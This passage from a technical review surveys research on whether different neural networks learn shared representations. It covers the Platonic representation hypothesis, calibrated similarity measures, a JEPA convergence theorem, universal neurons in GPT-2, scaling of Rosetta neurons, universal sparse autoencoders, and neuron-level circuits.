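Like architecture and training data, a model's size and accuracy did not explain how universal its dimensions were. The correlation with universality was 0.08 for the number of parameters and −0.04 for accuracy on ImageNet. The training task did matter in one controlled comparison of networks with the same architecture and training images. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise had the least universal. A network that had seen only faces scored about half as high as similar networks trained on varied objects. The negative results therefore apply only to networks with reasonably broad training.

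The lack of an effect of size or accuracy does not necessarily contradict the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that better models should be more alike. Huh and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models, whereas Mahner and colleagues averaged over all 162 models. Strong models could be converging with one another without becoming more similar to weak ones.

The dimensions that models do not share are harder to reconcile with full convergence. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarities. Universal dimensions were no more important than model-specific ones, so much of a vision model's geometry is still specific to that model.

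Some evidence suggests that the shared part reflects more than the habits of people who train networks. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted both neural activity in macaque visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74 across models) and human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). The pictures all showed everyday objects, though, so the result may not extend to images that matter less to people.

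None of this depends on single units, because rotating a representation leaves the similarities unchanged. A universal "food" dimension could therefore be encoded by one unit or spread over a thousand.

### Does the whole geometry converge?

Researchers also disagree about how far the Platonic representation hypothesis holds. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways that larger models can appear more alike when they are not. These problems are most serious for measures of global similarity such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all pictures at once, not just those between near neighbours.

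When a layer has many units and there are few pictures, even random, unrelated representations get a positive CKA score. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption goes with which picture and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. This shows what score chance alone would produce. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of those chance scores, the calibrated score is

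$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

for a measure whose maximum is 1. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, the CKA score had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them.

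This claim is narrower than the Platonic one and does not contradict it, since two networks with the same distances must also have the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues relied mostly on a neighbour measure, and its results hold up after the correction. However, the inference from shared neighbours to a shared model of reality loses support.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of the correction. The chance level of a best-of-all-layers score depends on the models' representations, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict that drop from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its original trend. They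 conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right because the result changes with the choice of layers.

*Back into Plato's Cave*, another critique from 2026, objects to the neighbour evidence because, with $k$ fixed, the overlap collapses when researchers use many more pictures. Shi and colleagues also examine this objection. With more pictures, networks must agree on much finer distinctions to pick the same neighbours. Among a million pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a dog are probably all very similar dogs, while among a thousand they may be assorted animals. When Shi and colleagues increased $k$ in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests. Networks seem to agree more on broad groupings than on details.

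### A theorem, up to a rotation

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks are trained to give similar representations to two related inputs, called a positive pair. A second term in the training objective stops them from giving every input the same representation.

The proof uses an idealised world with a finite number of states. Each kind of input, such as pictures or text, has a function $g_m$ that turns a state $z$ into an observation, and different states always give different observations. Balestriero and LeCun assume that the positive pairs link the same states in every kind of input, and that the best solution to the training problem is unique apart from rotation. Then there is one representation of the world, $h^*$, such that every optimally trained network $f_m$ satisfies

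$$f_m(g_m(z))=Q_m h^*(z)$$

for some rotation (or reflection) $Q_m$. The argument is short. The objective depends only on which states are paired and on the representations they receive, so a picture network and a text network are solving the same problem in different notation. If that problem has one solution up to rotation, both networks must arrive at it.

The choice of positive pairs is central to the theorem, and Balestriero and LeCun tested it by training a text network with 109 million parameters on pairs of texts describing the same scene. Its alignment with DINOv2 was 0.184, higher than the 0.154 of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They argue that ordinary language models align less efficiently because they learn to predict how a single document continues, and the continuation shares wording as well as subject with the text before it.

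A month later Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objected to the uniqueness assumption. If both inputs in a pair always show the same state, the training objective never relates one state to another, and many unrelated solutions are equally good. For example, with three equally likely states and a single-number representation, one network could assign the states values proportional to 1, −1 and 0, and another could use 1, 1 and −2. Both networks give matching inputs identical representations and have the required mean and variance once rescaled, but their values are uncorrelated, so no rotation will align them.

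This does not refute the theorem, which also allows pairs of different but related states, and those can make the solution unique. But it does mean that two views of one scene are not enough in the idealised world, although Balestriero and LeCun introduce the result in those terms. The experiments fall outside the theorem's assumptions anyway, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge, because real captions leave out much of what a picture shows. Their measurements are still good evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment, but they do not establish agreement up to a rotation.

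Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine whether individual units match. Rotating the representation leaves the value of the training objective unchanged, so the objective doesn't determine the axes. Two JEPAs could satisfy the theorem exactly and have no Rosetta neurons in their output layers. Shared units in earlier layers would need a separate explanation, such as the nonlinearities in the theory of Yamins and Nayebi.

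## What happens to shared units as models grow, and does it help interpretability?

Interpretability could take much less work if units are shared, since explanations would carry over from one model to the next, as Olah and colleagues hoped. Researchers also need some way to choose where to start when a single model has two million units. Recurrence would help, because a unit that several networks have learned separately is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

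Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for shared units across language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They expected these units to be monosemantic more often than others, and argued that researchers should study them first even if most units turn out to be unique to one model.

### Universal units in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that alternates attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, while MLP layers process each position separately. Each MLP layer has thousands of units and applies a nonlinearity to each one. A unit produces one number for every token (a word or part of a word).

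Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the copies and correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other four. They then took each unit's best correlation and subtracted the best it could reach with a randomly rotated layer, a baseline the 2023 vision search lacked. They called a unit universal if the difference, averaged over the four copies, exceeded 0.5.

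Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in GPT2-medium passed, or 1.3%, about the same share as in Pythia-160M. In GPT2-small, 4.2% passed. These shares are low, given that the compared networks had the same architecture and training data. The universal units fired rarely but strongly, as expected of units that respond to a single feature, and most had a clear interpretation. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, another fires in medical texts, and a third makes the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years.

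Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. The share of universal units rose from 4.7% after 100,000 training steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a unit as universal. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

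Nandan and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on these units. Setting the output of all universal units to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the other units had little effect. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 Small works almost as well without 94% of its MLP units, which is surprising enough to need replication. Removing the first layer's universal units did far more damage than removing those in any deeper layer, so the evidence that universal units matter throughout the network is weaker than the overall result suggests.

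### Counting shared units from small models to large ones

In June 2026 Dravid and colleagues reported how the number of Rosetta neurons changes with model size. They kept the correlation measure and the mutual nearest-neighbour rule from 2023 but set $K=1$, so a unit can have at most one partner in another model. They also searched only MLP units in transformers.

Language models can all process the same text, so the researchers compared them directly on about 10 million tokens, without a generator as a hub. Models often split words differently. One might split "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" and another into "unh" and "appy", so their tokens don't line up. The researchers therefore averaged each unit's activity over the whole word before correlating.

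The vision search still needs a generator, but one-step diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in a single pass, have replaced the GANs. The researchers generated 50,000 pictures spread evenly over the ImageNet classes, whereas each ImageNet dictionary in 2023 came from 1,600 pictures of one class. Generated pictures seem to substitute adequately for photographs. When the researchers matched two discriminative models, generated pictures gave about 93% as many matches as real ones, and most of the matches were the same.

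| | Model families | Parameters | Units per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Pythia, GPT-2, OPT, Qwen2.5 | 100 million to 30 billion | 40,000 to 2 million |
| Vision | OpenCLIP, DINOv2, Pixio, each matched with diffusion models | 80 million to 5 billion | 40,000 to 600,000 |

For each pair of families, the researchers matched models of similar size, from small to large. The number of shared units $R$ followed a power law in the number of units $N$:

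$$R=cN^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision. With $\alpha=0.6$, a model with ten times as many units has $10^{0.6}\approx 4$ times as many shared units, so the shared fraction falls to about 40% of what it was. The largest language models have 50 times as many units as the smallest, so they would have about ten times as many shared units, and the shared fraction would be about a fifth as large.

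The trend also held for units that matched across three families and for larger values of $K$. The power laws fit very well ($R^2$ around 0.99), but each curve has only three to six points, which makes a close fit easier to get. The direction of the trend is more certain than the exact exponent.

Mutual nearest neighbours exist even between unrelated networks, so the researchers ran two null controls. In the first, they matched untrained networks with random weights and found few matches, with no consistent growth as the networks got larger. In the second, they used trained networks but shuffled the input positions for one of them, so that each unit kept its usual range of values but no longer lined up with the other model's input. This left only 20 to 100 matches, again with no consistent growth. The shared units therefore depend on what the networks have learned and on their responses to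 the same inputs.

Unlike the control Gurnee and colleagues used, neither control rotates the axes of a trained layer, so neither removes matches that come only from similar geometry. The rule still sets no minimum correlation. With the fixed threshold of Gurnee and colleagues, the number of universal units falls from about 1,530 in GPT2-small to 1,253 in the larger GPT2-medium. Two models are too few to overturn a trend across several families, but the difference suggests that the growth may depend on how strong a correlation must be to count as a match.

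### Why the number might grow slowly

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for clean units. They rank features by how much each helps the network reduce its errors, and assume that the importance of the feature at rank $r$ is

$$w_r\propto r^{-\beta},\qquad \beta>1$$

With $\beta=2$, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

A feature's isolation score $s_r$ is the variance it contributes to the unit that isolates it best, divided by that unit's variance from everything else. A score of 9 means that the feature accounts for 90% of the unit's variance. If units in two networks isolate the same feature with score $s$, and the rest of their activity is unrelated, their correlation is $s/(1+s)$. This is 0.9 for a score of 9 but only 0.5 for a score of 1, so units that isolate a feature well are easier to match.

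A network with $N$ units has a limited budget for isolating features, and making an already clean unit cleaner brings diminishing returns. The network's best allocation solves

$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The solution is

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1$$

for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest. Features beyond the cutoff stay mixed together. As the network grows, it spends part of the extra budget on new features and part on further isolating the ones it already has, so the cutoff moves out only as $N^{1/\beta}$. If a feature needs a score of at least $\tau$ to produce a match, the number of shared units also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

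For example, let $\beta=2$, $\kappa=1$ and $\tau=3$. In a network with 10,000 units, the cutoff is at rank 101 and the top 50 features produce shared units. In a network with a million units, the cutoff is at rank 1,001 and the top 500 features produce them. The number of shared units therefore grows tenfold when the network grows a hundredfold. The isolation score of the tenth feature also rises, from about 100 to about 10,000.

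The measured exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.7, but Dravid and colleagues do not measure $\beta$ independently. The model therefore explains why growth is slow but does not predict the exponent, and its output follows a power law largely because importance is assumed to follow one. Simulations reproduced the expected exponents, but the researchers gave the simulated units the isolation scores that the model predicts. The simulations therefore show that the matching procedure can recover such a pattern, but they do not show that real networks have it.

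The model's other prediction, which Dravid and colleagues call the Neuron Polarization Effect, provides a more useful test. As networks grow, shared units should become cleaner on average, while the rest remain mixed.

### Do shared units become more selective?

In language models, the researchers examined which tokens each unit promotes by comparing its output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. They then measured the excess kurtosis of the results, which is high when a few tokens stand out from the rest. The average rose with model size for shared units in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 and stayed near zero for the other units. This measure suits units that directly affect the next-word prediction, but it can miss a selective unit that works mainly through later layers.

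GPT-5.4 classified a vision model's unit as monosemantic if a single visual feature explained all 20 images that most activated it, based on the images and their activation maps. In larger OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and diffusion models, the share of units classified as monosemantic was higher among shared units and lower among the others.

To check the judge, the researchers asked it to predict which of ten new pictures would activate a unit. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The task was fairly easy because the five incorrect options in each set came from the half of the pictures that activated the unit least. It also tests whether the judge can recognise what a unit responds to, which differs slightly from deciding whether the unit responds to only one thing. That decision depends on how broad a feature may be. As Dravid and colleagues point out, a unit that fires for cats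 and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if each species is a separate feature.

These measures are indirect, but they agree across text and images, and both populations changed with size roughly as the model predicts. This is fairly good evidence that polarisation occurs on average, though any particular shared unit may not be monosemantic.

Larger models also had more specialised shared units. As the Pythia models grew, code and mathematics made up more of the texts that most activated these units, relative to their share of the data. Randomly chosen unshared units showed no such shift. All the Pythia models learned from the same data, so the shift did not come from larger models seeing more code.

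The most practical test used one shared unit in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. The researchers measured the unit's activation on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. They selected the functions that activated it most, stopping when they had as much code as there was JavaScript in the collection. They then trained GPT2-1.5B further on the selected code and tested it on new JavaScript. F1 measures how well the selection matches the real JavaScript functions, where 1 is perfect. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the test code, so lower is better.

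| How the training code was chosen | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| By an unshared JavaScript unit | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| By the shared JavaScript unit | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| By the true labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The shared unit, chosen using other data, did almost as well as the true labels, which shows that a single unit can be an excellent detector. The comparison with unshared units is much weaker evidence because it involves only one unit of each kind and one language. The unshared unit also fired on PHP and other web code, and a different one might have done better.

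### How far can shared units take interpretability?

In the capacity model, the shared units carry the most important features, so a shrinking fraction of shared units need not make them less useful for explaining a large model. In the example above, the top 50 features have about 98% of the total importance and the top 500 have 99.8%, so the shared units would cover more of that total even as their fraction fell.

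It is uncertain whether real networks work this way. The removal experiment by Nandan and colleagues suggests that they do, but Mahner and colleagues found that universal dimensions in vision models were no more important than model-specific ones. Importance here also means usefulness for reducing average error. A rare behaviour that matters to a safety auditor may have little effect on that average, in which case the features behind it would stay mixed.

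Shared units also leave out much of what a network does. Dravid and colleagues note that computation may depend on attention, circuits or directions spread over many units, and these need not appear as matched units. They also searched only language models that had not undergone post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so it is unknown how many shared units survive in the models most people use.

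DINOv3 is a clear exception to the scaling law because its number of shared units did not rise steadily with size, although DINOv2 followed the trend. DINOv3's training keeps some internal statistics close to their values from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how individual units come to represent features. If so, the growth of shared units depends on training choices that developers may change for unrelated reasons.

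Matching units between models takes a moderate amount of compute. Matching two models of about 100 million parameters takes 4 GPU-hours, and matching two of about 30 billion takes 192. The search compares every unit in one model with every unit in the other, so matching two models with two million units each requires four trillion correlations. This is practical for a few important models, but less so for every pair in a large collection.

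The saving also depends on whether an explanation of one model's unit also fits its partner in another model, which the 2026 experiments do not test directly. The JavaScript filter used only the Pythia unit. To test this directly, researchers could write an explanation based on one model's unit and measure how well it predicts the partner's activity, including on inputs that activate both units only weakly.

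### Learning shared features instead

A sparse autoencoder can find features that don't have their own unit. It is a small network that represents a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, and each feature can be a direction spread over many units. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary for three vision models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from images and text) and a ViT classifier.

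Each model $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and decoder $D^{(i)}$, but all three use the same list of 6,144 features. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model turns its activity $A^{(i)}$ into a few active features. The three decoders then try to rebuild the activity of all three models from those features, which gives the training error

$$\sum_j\left\lVert A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})D^{(j)}\right\rVert$$

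This error stays low only if feature 500 in DINOv2 also helps rebuild the activations of SigLIP and the classifier. More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models. They ranged from colours and curves to the faces of animals in a group.

Thasarathan and colleagues criticise the Rosetta method for searching models after training, which takes a lot of compute and gives no way to translate one model's activity into another's. Their own training took little compute, about three days on one GPU, but it covered only the final layer of three models.

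They also report that the more often a feature fires in all three models together, the more it contributes to rebuilding the activity, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among the features that fire together most. But a common feature will tend to score higher on both measures just because it fires often, so the correlation is weak evidence that shared features matter more than equally common unshared ones or should be studied first.

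The main disadvantage of a universal autoencoder is that its training encourages features that serve all three models. Rosetta neurons already exist in each model, so their recurrence is evidence about what the models learned separately. Only 23% to 38% of the universal autoencoder's features closely matched a feature in an autoencoder trained on one model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues take this to mean that joint training discovers features that separate training misses, but some of the features could also be products of the joint training. The most widely shared features were more likely to appear in both kinds of autoencoder, which makes them more credible.

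Universal autoencoders can also find features that only some models have, such as features for perspective and depth found only in DINOv2. Rosetta matching, by contrast, leaves unmatched units unexplained.

### The return to neurons

Much recent interpretability work relies on sparse autoencoders because researchers regard single units as too mixed to interpret. In 2026 some researchers began to question this view. De Varda and colleagues summarise *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, as arguing that neurons and circuits are already interpretable enough to study directly.

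Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide experimental support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the units that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". To test a candidate circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activity and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also replaced only the circuit's units and checked whether the preference disappeared.

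About 200 MLP units were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, which is close to the number of autoencoder features needed. Units had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons measured the MLP layer's output, after the layer had mixed the units together. Measuring the units themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each unit's effect removed the remaining difference between units and autoencoder features.

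Using neurons requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the model and leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that handle one step of a longer inference, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering them. These interventions are stronger evidence that a model uses its units than anything in the Rosetta experiments. But a small circuit can still consist of polysemantic units, and Arora and colleagues did not test whether other models have matching units.

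*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) adds evidence from a simpler setting, MLPs trained on clustered data. Many of the active units specialised in one cluster, and a substantial share of those responded mainly to inputs from it. Ordinary training can therefore produce such selective units, though real text and images are much less neatly clustered.

De Varda and colleagues take a middle position. They found that linear predictors of grammar and word meaning use fewer units on a model's original axes than on randomly rotated ones, which supports looking at single units. But the best rotation did much better than the original axes on linguistic features, as it had in comparisons between models. They conclude that most of the relevant structure does not lie along single axes, so methods that look for directions are still needed. They did not test MLP units, which may be closer to the best axes.
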